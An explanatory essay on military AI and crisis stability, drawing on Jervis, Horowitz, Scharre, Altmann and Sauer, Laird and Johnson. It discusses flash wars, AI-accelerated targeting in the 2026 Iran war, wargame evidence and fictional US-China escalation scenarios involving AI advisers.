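# Military AI, Decision Speed and the Risk of Escalation Spirals

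## Crisis stability, escalation spirals and why militaries want speed

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, recommend targets, advise commanders and, in some weapons, select and attack targets without further human input. Much of its appeal is speed. Since the late 2010s, some strategists have worried that this speed could leave leaders too little time to manage a crisis between armed rivals, turning a confrontation that neither government wanted into a war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined the problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, and other writers warn of a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. James Johnson, who writes on AI and nuclear strategy, worries more about misperception. Others think the danger depends on how secure states feel about their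 nuclear forces and on which jobs they give to AI. They all draw on theories that political scientists developed during the Cold War to explain how states that would prefer peace end up fighting.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone else, but states have few options as harmless as that. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast or overseas trade, whatever the British intended.

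Jervis explained the logic with the Stag Hunt, a game that goes back to Rousseau. Several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter's first choice is to share the stag, the second is to catch a rabbit while the others wait, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the last is to stay at his post after someone else has left. A hunter who suspects that another will run therefore has a reason to run first, even though he would rather share the stag.

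The strength of that reason depends mainly on how bad the worst outcome would be. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does before responding, but if one attack could destroy it, its leaders have to act on the first ambiguous sign. Weapons also matter, and Jervis asked two questions about them. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, and the answer mostly governs arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's attack, and the answer governs what happens in a crisis. If the side that strikes first has an advantage, each government has a reason to attack, knows that its rival has the same reason, and so has a further reason to hurry. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for situations in which neither side gains by striking first.

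The dilemma can operate when everybody understands it perfectly. The spiral model, which Jervis set out in a 1976 book, adds a mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. One state threatens or punishes another, expecting better behaviour in return.
2. The other's leaders, frightened or angry, widen their aims or become readier to use force.
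3. The first state's leaders take this as unprovoked malice, because they assume the other side knows it has nothing to fear from them.
4. They conclude that the first dose was too mild and give a stronger one, and two states with only minor differences can end up at war.

Tensions can escalate when a state assumes that only a country with hostile intentions would object to its defensive measures. Jervis found an example in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation feeling threatened by the treaty should recall the proverb that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of guilt. When states respond with arms or military movements instead of threats, the result is what the AI debate calls an escalation spiral, in which each side's defensive step looks like a threat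 to the other and draws a stronger step in return.

The deterrence model gives the opposite advice, because it treats concessions as the mistake that leads to war. A government gives way in the hope of calming its rival, but the rival concludes that threats work and makes new demands. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far, and war follows. British policy towards Hitler is the standard case. According to Jervis, the British had learned from the First World War to look for limited and legitimate grievances behind German behaviour, and they applied that lesson to Hitler, who had no intention of stopping.

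Whether restraint calms a crisis or invites attack depends on the rival. According to the handout, firmness is safest against an aggressor who knows he is the aggressor, while concessions are less risky when the other side's claims are legitimate and the concessions would not help it take more. Leaders in a crisis seldom know these things for certain. The same uncertainty applies to proposals to slow military AI, since a pause could reassure an insecure rival but tempt an ambitious one.

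Better information would not end every spiral either. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, distinguishes spirals of blunder, where governments misjudge how others will respond or what they care about, from spirals of tragedy, where a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbours but sees no other way to be safe. Intelligence and diplomacy can correct a blunder, but ending a spiral of tragedy requires changing the underlying situation, for example with weapons that protect their owner without endangering anyone else.

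### July 1914

The usual illustration is the outbreak of the First World War. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. The crisis moved slowly through diplomacy for a month, then sped up. The Tsar agreed to general mobilisation on 30 July (Rickard 2007, *30 July 1914*). On 31 July, Russia made the order public, Austria-Hungary ordered general mobilisation, and Germany declared a "state of danger of war", which Rickard's *31 July 1914* describes as the first step towards mobilising. Germany began to mobilise and declared war on Russia the next day.

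Military timetables help to explain the rush. Germany's Schlieffen Plan allowed six weeks to defeat France before the army turned east, on the assumption that Russia would need about that long to assemble its troops. Once Russia had started, every day that passed left Germany less time, as Sass (2014) points out in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. Jervis adds that both sides expected whoever moved first to disrupt the other's mobilisation and win a decisive lead, and each knew the other expected this too. The generals acted on this belief, although it was mistaken. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender, as Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive*. In the same week, the same governments felt no pressure to send their ships out first, because everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal forts would punish an attacking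 fleet.

Historians have disputed this reading for a century. In *The New History of World War I*, Lieber argues that German leaders knowingly provoked the war to dominate the continent, rather than out of fear that their enemies would move first. If Lieber is right, Germany in 1914 looks more like the aggressor in the deterrence model. The mobilisations still show how a spiral would work, but they are weak evidence that one caused the war.

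### Kinds of stability, kinds of escalation

Strategists treat crisis stability as one part of strategic stability. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reviewed the journal issue in which Horowitz's article appeared. The issue's editors, Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, divided strategic stability into peacetime stability, where rivals have no incentive to engage in an arms race; crisis stability, where they have no incentive to strike first; and wartime stability, where they have no incentive to escalate a war. Heather Williams, writing in the same issue, left out wartime stability. Grauer asks whether a technology that is harmless in peacetime and in a crisis, but encourages escalation once fighting starts, makes the world less stable overall, and finds no agreed answer.

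In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) denied that states were in an AI arms race, partly because one estimate put American military spending on AI research at about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, some 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. He still thought AI could make wars faster and harder to stop.

Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a government raises the stakes on purpose, to win or to avoid losing, as Germany did in Lieber's account. Inadvertent escalation results from intentional acts whose effect on the opponent nobody foresaw. In Van Evera's account, American forces advanced towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, in 1950 because the US government failed to understand that China saw a vital interest in keeping them away. China then entered the war. Accidental escalation begins with a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised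 act. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and a similar mistake in a worse crisis could have started a wider war. The three types need different remedies. Careful testing reduces accidents but offers little protection against inadvertent escalation, which can happen even when every weapon works as designed.

Whether a nuclear power gains by striking another first depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, a surprise attack is suicidal and both can wait. Jervis recounts that some American analysts around 1960 therefore thought the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

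A state that doubts its forces would survive can adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the temptation persists even for the United States and Russia, whose arsenals ought to survive a first strike, because a large strike could still leave the victim at a severe disadvantage. Leaders would have minutes to decide whether the warning was real. Another precaution is predelegation, which gives subordinate commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under set conditions. This guards against an attack that kills the leadership or cuts its communications, but it also allows more people to start a nuclear war, with less information.

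### The pull towards speed

Commanders still want to move quickly, because the faster side in a battle usually has the advantage. Military writers often describe combat as a loop that the American strategist John Boyd broke into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A force that completes the loop sooner acts while its enemy is still trying to understand the situation. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for letting commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

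Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, imagined a rival handing its decisions to "Terminators" while American machines only assist people. If the Terminators "make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" Scharre calls this a classic security dilemma. He thinks that, given the limits of AI in 2021, people and machines deciding together would make the best decisions, but machines working alone are quicker. One side automates to gain an edge, the other automates to keep up, and both may end up with less control over their forces and no lasting advantage. The argument assumes that faster decisions can beat better ones often enough to force the slower side to automate too, which is plausible for missile defence and much less obvious for planning a campaign.

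Automation has gone furthest in missile defence. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships is a last defence against anti-ship missiles, and its crew can set it to find and fire on them by itself. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, explains that the ship could be lost in the seconds a sailor would need to approve each shot. Aegis, the larger combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, also has an automatic mode. Scharre notes that such defences date back to at least the 1980s and that navies and armies have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. Even so, there have been fatal mistakes. In 2003 the Patriot, a land-based air defence system, fired on friendly forces in Iraq, and Leys connects those incidents with operators who had learned to trust its software (an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement).

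Leys uses a scheme from Human Rights Watch to sort weapons by the human role. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and decides to attack. With a human on the loop, the machine selects and attacks, but a supervisor can override it. With a human out of the loop, the machine does both and nobody can override it. A Phalanx in automatic mode has a human on the loop as long as someone is watching and can switch it off. Leys doubts that this supervision means much once the weapon acts faster than the supervisor can react. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board dislikes the scheme for a different reason: the division of tasks between people and computers can change several times during one mission. It prefers to ask which tasks each performs.

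### Tempo in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of how fast militaries now operate. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and command platform powered by Palantir. Maven picked out priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them, according to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The number of targets struck passed 13,000 within 38 days. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan reports that, by Cooper's account, AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. It also helped protect aircrews by cutting the time warnings took to reach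 a cockpit from twenty or thirty minutes to two or three seconds.

People decide whether to act on Maven's recommendations, so a human was formally in the loop. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check targets. On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not published its findings. The pace of the strikes also did not decide the war. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November.

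The campaign is good evidence of fast targeting but not of a spiral between equals, because Washington deliberately started the war against a much weaker country, and the machine-speed targeting that made the campaign notable was American. Al-Monitor (2026) quoted a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that a system that can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, but Work's question was about an adversary that has the same system.

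## The case that speed makes escalation harder to stop

If two evenly matched rivals could both find and strike targets as fast as American forces did in Iran, each would have to worry about losing much of its force before its leaders could meet. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. It focuses on two features of these weapons. They may operate faster than weapons under human control, and they leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. The effect of both depends on how well the weapons work, which nobody could say with confidence in 2019. Rivals also have trouble judging each other's weapons, because a weapon's behaviour depends on software that they cannot see.

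### The incentive to strike first

Speed can favour the attacker, because a fast enough strike could destroy an enemy's forces before anyone orders them to respond. Burgess Laird, a defence researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state expecting such a strike has a reason to attack first, rather than fight back "from a greatly weakened position".

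According to Grauer, Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* also argues that governments may hesitate because they are unsure their own weapons will work and do not know how the enemy has programmed the weapons that might respond.

An invented example shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a government in a crisis can either strike or wait. It loses nothing if peace holds, 100 if the rival strikes first, and 80 if it strikes first itself, because the rival would still hit back. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, the government loses 100*p* on average by waiting. Striking leads to a smaller loss only when 100*p* is more than 80, so the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 80 per cent likely.

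Suppose that faster weapons let the attacker destroy more of the rival's forces before they can respond. If this cuts the loss from striking first from 80 to 40, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. But if the strike has a 25 per cent chance of failing, and failure means a loss of 100, the expected loss from striking first is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55, and the threshold rises to 55 per cent. Laird's worry is about the loss from absorbing a strike. If faster enemy weapons raised that loss from 100 to 200, while the loss from striking first stayed at 80, the threshold would again be 40 per cent.

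A low threshold is more dangerous when each government knows that the other has one too. Suppose two governments have thresholds of 40 per cent, and after a clash at sea each puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent. Both would wait, but neither knows how frightened the other is, so each has to allow for the possibility that the other's estimate is 50 per cent. A rival that frightened would attack if its threshold were 40 per cent, though it would still wait if its threshold were 80 per cent. Each government therefore has to raise its own estimate, and if the estimate reaches 45 per cent, both have a reason to strike even though nothing has happened since the clash. If one then puts its forces on alert as a precaution, the other's estimate rises again, and an escalation spiral leads to war in fewer steps.

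Doubt about a weapon's reliability could stop this, since 45 per cent is below the threshold of 55. But the doubt can calm a rival only if the rival can see it, and governments have good reason to hide it, because a weapon that everyone thinks is unreliable deters nobody. The example shows the direction of speed's effect but not its size, because it leaves out options other than striking and waiting, such as dispersing forces or negotiating, and because leaders in most crises probably put the chance of an attack well below 40 per cent.

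Doubts about AI may restrain real governments. The Belfer Center's *U.S. China Relations* predicts that Washington would probably not use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Senior policymakers, worried about escalation and unable to see how advanced AI models reach their outputs, would limit autonomous systems to jobs such as collecting intelligence or laying advanced smart mines. However, a blockade gives leaders time to be careful, and they might choose differently if they expected missiles within the hour.

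### Arms races and arms control

Horowitz did not expect autonomous weapons to set off an arms race in the short term, but was less sure about the long term. Military officers dislike fielding systems they do not trust, which slows deployment, but fear of what others are building could overcome their unease. Arms control is also harder because diplomats would have to write binding limits on a technology whose abilities nobody fully understands.

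The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both belong to a group that campaigns for robot arms control, were more pessimistic. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), they expected an arms race as soon as one leading state deployed such weapons. Nuclear weapons take rare materials and a huge state programme, whereas autonomous weapons need sensors that carmakers also buy and software that a rival can copy or steal. They agreed with Horowitz that arms control would be difficult, but for a more practical reason. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and its owner could change the software back minutes after inspectors left. They proposed fitting weapons with sealed recorders that would let investigators check whether a person had chosen the target, though this might expose a violation only after the attack.

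### Flash crashes and flash wars

Leaders with an incentive to strike first still weigh the decision, but in a flash war the fighting moves faster than they can decide. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) introduced this danger to a wide audience by comparing it to stock markets, where trading programs compete over microseconds. A program that sells when prices fall pushes them down further, which can cause other programs to sell, and the market can crash within minutes even though no trader wanted it to.

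The best-known case is the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, in which high-frequency computer trading played an essential part. Altmann and Sauer also cite a case from April 2011, when the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

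Altmann and Sauer imagine something similar with weapons. Two rivals in a severe crisis have deployed swarms of drones close to each other. Each swarm might lose if it waited for a person to decide, so its software must respond to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or shooting back. Sun glint that the software classifies as a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could start the shooting. After that, each side's fire is a real attack, and the other side's software responds to it as designed.

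More testing would help only with the first part of that sequence. Engineers can test their own weapons for sensor errors and malfunctions, but they cannot test them against software that the enemy keeps secret. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the same point about military AI in general, arguing that opposing systems will probably first interact in a real confrontation because no country will reveal what its own can do.

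Markets stop runaway programs with a "circuit breaker" that suspends trading when prices move too fast, as happened in 2010. This works because a single authority can impose the same pause on everyone, but no such authority exists between states. If one side programmed its swarm to cease fire after ten seconds and the other side's swarm kept shooting, the side that paused would lose the battle.

During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack several times, once because of sunlight reflecting off clouds and once because someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Each time, people checked, found the error and held back. They had time to check because even a ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Altmann and Sauer fear that militaries will give up this kind of checking to win fights that last seconds.

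The nearest substitute may be an agreement that governments reach before a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Countries would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. This could keep some swarms from meeting unexpectedly and would make accidents easier to explain, but it could not stop an exchange already under way. Altmann and Sauer also considered a deal to keep swarms apart and put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but doubted that any country with such weapons would give up so much military capability.

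The comparison with markets has weak points. A trading program can send new orders at almost no cost, whereas a swarm has a fixed number of drones and limited ammunition, so many flash wars would end on their own. Altmann and Sauer also acknowledge that autonomous weapons could shoot at their own side faster than anyone could intervene, which gives militaries a selfish reason to keep people involved. But markets usually recover from a crash, while a government that has lost a fleet in two minutes has to decide how to respond.

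### Fast decisions, slow weapons

A stronger objection is that the travel time of forces and weapons gives leaders a chance to stop escalation. Software may choose a target in milliseconds, but a ship still needs days to cross an ocean, and an army cannot invade a country faster than its vehicles can drive. While a missile is in flight, the defender usually gains much more by checking the warning against other sensors than by deciding at once. On this view, leaders can lose control of events only where the decision is the slowest step, as in cyber operations, some fights with lasers and battles between forces that are already close together.

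The war with Iran fits this view fairly well. Both sides used AI to find targets, and AI Frontiers describes a contest in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them. One military analysis called it a "90-second war", yet the contest went on for months. Very short engagements can evidently occur within a long war without setting its overall pace. However, Altmann and Sauer expected runaway escalation only between opponents that both have autonomous weapons.

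Warning time can also shrink even when travel time does not. Boost-glide weapons, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere on the way to their target, are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. AI Frontiers estimates that this could reduce the time for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. If so, leaders would lose much of the delay that the objection relies on.

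Defenders of the flash-war argument also reply that even a short, local fight can disturb nuclear systems. A cyber exchange might spread into networks that carry nuclear warnings or orders, and the victim could take the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. Laird gives a physical example, set around 2030. Russia has invaded the Baltic states, and to help drive the invaders out, NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same kinds of radars and command networks as its conventional ones. An attack that NATO considers routine could look to Moscow like the start of an attempt to disarm it, and Russian leaders might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still can.

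This would be inadvertent escalation, but slower missiles aimed at the same radars would cause the same alarm, so speed is not the root of the problem. Caitlin Talmadge, whose work Laird draws on, published a study of Cold War technologies in the same journal issue as *When Speed Kills*. Grauer reports that she found the technologies seldom created a reason to escalate on their own, but could accelerate pressures that came from political and military decisions. Swarms in Kaliningrad fit that description because they would leave less time for NATO to explain its intentions, and for Moscow to work out whether its nuclear forces were really under attack.

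Laird also doubts that autonomous weapons would leave governments much room to signal to each other. A commander who slows an offensive may be offering a pause for talks. Weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity could respond to the lull by advancing, and might treat a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. Slower weapons would not solve this problem, because software would still be interpreting the signals.

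### From conventional speed to nuclear posture

Fast conventional weapons could also make nuclear war more likely, even if no one automates nuclear launches. As Horowitz argues in his 2026 article, a government that fears it could lose a conventional war in hours may also fear that its leaders will be dead or cut off before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It can prepare by adopting launch on warning or predelegation, but this increases the risk that a false alarm or a frightened officer starts a nuclear war.

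Time pressure also affects the quality of decisions. Horowitz expects speed to push leaders towards what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as quick, intuitive judgement and away from slower deliberation. Leaders could also lose the time to reject dangerous options. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered came up in the frantic first days, and they had time to discard them. Laird adds that, once a war has begun, the fear of losing at machine speed could drive a state to use nuclear weapons.

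Horowitz also gives counterarguments. Nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, and those plans assume that leaders will be under stress and short of time. A country that loses its army quickly can still retaliate if its submarines are safe, so rapid defeat does not necessarily weaken nuclear deterrence. Leaders also like to keep control over escalation, which gives them a reason to resist predelegation. These arguments are good for countries with secure arsenals and separate nuclear communications, but weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a conventional attack could then cut off the nuclear forces too. Horowitz finds no empirical evidence to settle the matter, and in his theory the outcome depends on how far governments trust AI and their second-strike capability.

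### Evidence from wargames

No two countries have fought a flash war, so researchers have turned to wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), to which Laird contributed, describes the most relevant one. Players in a conventional conflict had AI and autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

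The players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Handing control to a machine shows the opponent that you will not back down, but it also removes the person who could back down if the signal failed. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, though allies and enemies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment.

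RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more wargames with other scenarios. One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. Without a slower version for comparison, it also cannot show that the same players would have avoided escalation with more time. The game dealt with conventional conflict, so it did not test whether a fast conventional war would lead to riskier nuclear postures.

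Later experiments have studied other questions. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to explore how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in fights between companies of American and opposing troops. The experiment is useful for judging whether autonomy wins battles, but less useful for studying escalation, because company commanders do not decide whether a crisis becomes a war.

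*Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to testing the argument about speed. It put 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an autonomous weapon misfires, and compared their choices with those of language models playing the same roles. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained, but not how fast the crisis moved. A direct test would give similar groups the same crisis and weapons, and change only how long they had to respond.

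## Johnson's case that AI breeds misperception between nuclear rivals

Extra time helps leaders only if they can tell what their rival is doing. James Johnson, of the University of Aberdeen, thinks AI will make that harder. He set out his argument in two articles in 2020, expanded it in the book *AI and the Bomb* (2023), and used it in 2024 to dispute the idea that a nuclear stalemate keeps small wars from escalating.

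Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (2020) that AI is unlikely to upset the nuclear balance by itself, but that it amplifies what other weapons already do, for example by helping a missile find its target or a drone swarm get through air defences. He treats AI as the product of a longer trend, in which computers sped up war and armed forces mixed their nuclear and conventional systems. That trend would probably have continued without AI.

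Johnson also thinks that what a government believes about its rival's AI can matter as much as what the AI can do. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are hard to find, which gives their owners a second-strike capability. Some experts expect swarms of underwater drones to track them. Others reply that a drone's sensors are unlikely to detect a deeply submerged submarine, its battery limits its range, and the ocean is too big to search. Johnson thinks that whoever is right, suspecting a rival of being able to track one's submarines is enough to breed distrust, especially if one side's arsenal is much weaker than the other's.

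### How rivals misread each other

The simplest mechanism is an "AI-security dilemma". Suppose a country builds software to watch for signs of a nuclear attack, such as missile launchers leaving their bases. It wants earlier warning, but the software could also help it aim a first strike. The rival cannot inspect the code, so it assumes that a first strike is the purpose and disperses its launchers. The software then detects that movement, which is one of the signs of attack it was built to find. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), Johnson doubts that better intelligence would calm the two rivals, because both would need equal access to it, confidence in its accuracy and good intentions.

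Johnson cites the Cold War precedent of VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union developed to warn of an American first strike. The biased data fed into it deepened the Kremlin's fear that Washington was seeking first-strike superiority.

Johnson's account of inadvertent escalation builds on the political scientist Barry Posen, who studied how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might have turned nuclear. Posen worried about conventional attacks that damage nuclear forces as a side effect. NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines might also sink submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and Moscow could mistake the losses for the start of a campaign to disarm it. Posen gave three reasons why governments might not anticipate this. Under the security dilemma, each side regards its own moves as defensive. Military organisations prefer offensive plans, which involve attacking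 targets deep in enemy territory. And in the fog of war, leaders do not know exactly what their forces have hit, or why the enemy is hitting theirs.

In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisits this Cold War thinking and argues that AI can aggravate each of Posen's causes by making intentions harder to read, making a fast offensive more tempting and adding deliberate deception to the fog of war. Deepfakes, bots and doctored data can reach the public, intelligence analysts and the software that advises leaders. Leaders may then have plenty of information but be unable to tell which of it is false, whereas in Posen's account they mostly lacked information.

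Drone swarms could add use-them-or-lose-them pressure, which pushes a state to fire its nuclear weapons because it expects to lose them. Johnson imagines swarms that locate mobile missile launchers, jam or destroy the defences around them and clear the way for a larger attack. The weaker state could feel this pressure before losing any warheads, because it would see its defences disappear without knowing whether the attacker meant to stop there. Hypersonic weapons add doubt about whether an incoming warhead is nuclear or conventional. Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, gives the example of China's DF-ZF, a manoeuvrable glide vehicle that can carry either. He accepts that AI could also steady a crisis, since better surveillance might give leaders more time and drones with longer endurance might strengthen a second-strike capability.

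In a catalytic war, a third party sets two nuclear states against each other. Johnson's Modern War Institute article *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* opens with a 2016 case in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction.

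An outsider might use AI to fake a leader's speech convincingly, or to break into a warning network and plant signs of an attack. If the victim put its forces on alert, its rival would see a real alert and have to respond without knowing the cause. The 2016 case shows that even a crude fake can fool a minister, but that a public denial can be enough to correct the mistake when neither side expects an attack within the hour.

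### Small wars under a nuclear stalemate

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, examines a puzzle that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s. If two states can destroy each other, neither wants an all-out war, so each may feel freer to start a small one.

Johnson prefers the "brinkmanship model" of conflict between nuclear rivals to the more usual "red-line model". In the red-line model, fear of nuclear war limits the violence, so there is little risk that a small conflict will turn nuclear. In the brinkmanship model, states provoke small conflicts partly because these might get out of control. A government cannot credibly threaten a suicidal war, but it can raise the odds of a disaster that nobody chooses, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Johnson thinks AI leaves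 more to chance because it cuts the time to reconsider and adds new ways to misread the other side.

Johnson also doubts that better technology would make brinkmanship safer. He borrows a comparison from Jervis, in which two drivers playing Chicken are given better brakes and drive faster until the game is as frightening as before. The comparison also weakens Johnson's case, because drivers who knew their brakes were bad would slow down. In 2020 he allowed that uncertainty about AI might make an adversary more cautious. His argument therefore depends on leaders underestimating how much control they have lost, which is plausible if they trust their software.

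### A flash war, move by move

Johnson's 2022 article includes a short story about a war over Taiwan in 2025. In the story, the United States and China have both rushed AI advisers into service without proper testing, though people approve every attack. The American adviser is the Strategic Prediction and Recommendation System (SPRS), and the Chinese one is the Strategic and Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS).

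| Time | What happens | How each side reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30–06:50 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel that is spying in Taiwan's waters, and sinks it. Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the incident. | American officials visited Taipei the day before, so Beijing has reason to suspect a provocation. |
| 07:15–07:25 | Cyber intrusions against American and Taiwanese forces increase. Chinese anti-satellite craft manoeuvre defensively, automated supply systems start up and mobile nuclear launchers move. | SPRS combines defensive and hostile signs into one impending threat and recommends a show of force. The White House approves an autonomous bomber flight over the strait. |
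| 07:35–07:50 | Washington intends the flight as a deterrent. Communications between the Pentagon and its Pacific command increase. | SIAS interprets the traffic as a sign of a coming American strike and recommends hitting first. Chinese leaders approve a conventional attack on American bases, including Guam. |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the Chinese attack. | The warning is correct, but SPRS recommends a limited nuclear strike in the belief that it will make Beijing stop. |

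A limited nuclear exchange follows and kills millions. SPRS correctly detected the attack at the end, but there would have been no attack if Beijing had not mistaken a show of force for preparations to strike.

The plot closely resembles one in *The Machine Beneath* by Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers writing in the military journal *PRISM*. There, too, a collision sinks a Chinese vessel, two AI advisers interpret what follows, and an American show of force prompts a Chinese first strike. The war lasts less than two hours. Both stories stress that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

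Johnson moved the war from the South China Sea to Taiwan and gave disinformation a larger part, while the officers' story puts more weight on automated preparations. In it, China has connected its adviser directly to logistics, cyber and space systems, so these start preparing for war without an order. The American adviser reports the activity as a warning sign. Leaders still choose every attack, but they trust the advice as drivers trust a map app. The American system even predicts correctly that China will answer a nuclear strike in kind and spare the American homeland. The disaster still happens because the system was only asked how to win the next exchange.

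Because the two stories resemble each other, they amount to a single argument. Johnson reused his version in 2024, moving the events to 2030. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, *AI and the Bomb* also opens with a US-Chinese flash war that lasts under two hours.

Johnson defends fiction as a way to think about a kind of war for which there are no data. He asks authors to use feasible technology, account for their assumptions and consider other outcomes, and he admits that such stories often rest on hypotheses nobody could disprove. He still holds that his scenarios support the brinkmanship model, but they cannot, because he chose what happens in them. He decided that both advisers would recommend attacks and that leaders would agree within minutes. If one leader had telephoned the other at 07:30, there might have been no war. A scenario can show which steps a war would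 require, and therefore where a delay or better testing might stop it, but not how likely any of those steps is.

### Politics or technology?

Critics can accept every step of Johnson's story and still deny that AI caused the war. The story fits rather well with Talmadge's finding that Cold War technologies mostly sped up existing pressures. By the time of the collision, the two governments have abandoned diplomacy and let hawkish generals set the tone. Two nuclear powers would still be disputing an island and expecting the worst without the AI, which would have little to misread if there were no dispute.

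The political scientist Matthew Kroenig also puts geopolitics first, but in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) he argues that a new weapon's effect depends on who has it. It may help to keep the peace if its owner is content with the existing order, whereas a state that wants to overturn that order may use it to attack. Kroenig's argument therefore supports an American lead over China and Russia, while Johnson wants nuclear powers to keep their nuclear systems simple, robust and separate from conventional ones.

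Johnson's best reply is that he never claimed AI was the original cause. He called it a "natural manifestation" of an established trend, and he counts great-power rivalry among the conditions that make it dangerous. But something that only speeds up a crisis can still determine how it ends, since governments that might settle a dispute in a week may fail to settle it in 85 minutes. Johnson can also use the security dilemma to answer Kroenig, because the same American lead that Kroenig finds reassuring would make Beijing doubt its second-strike capability.

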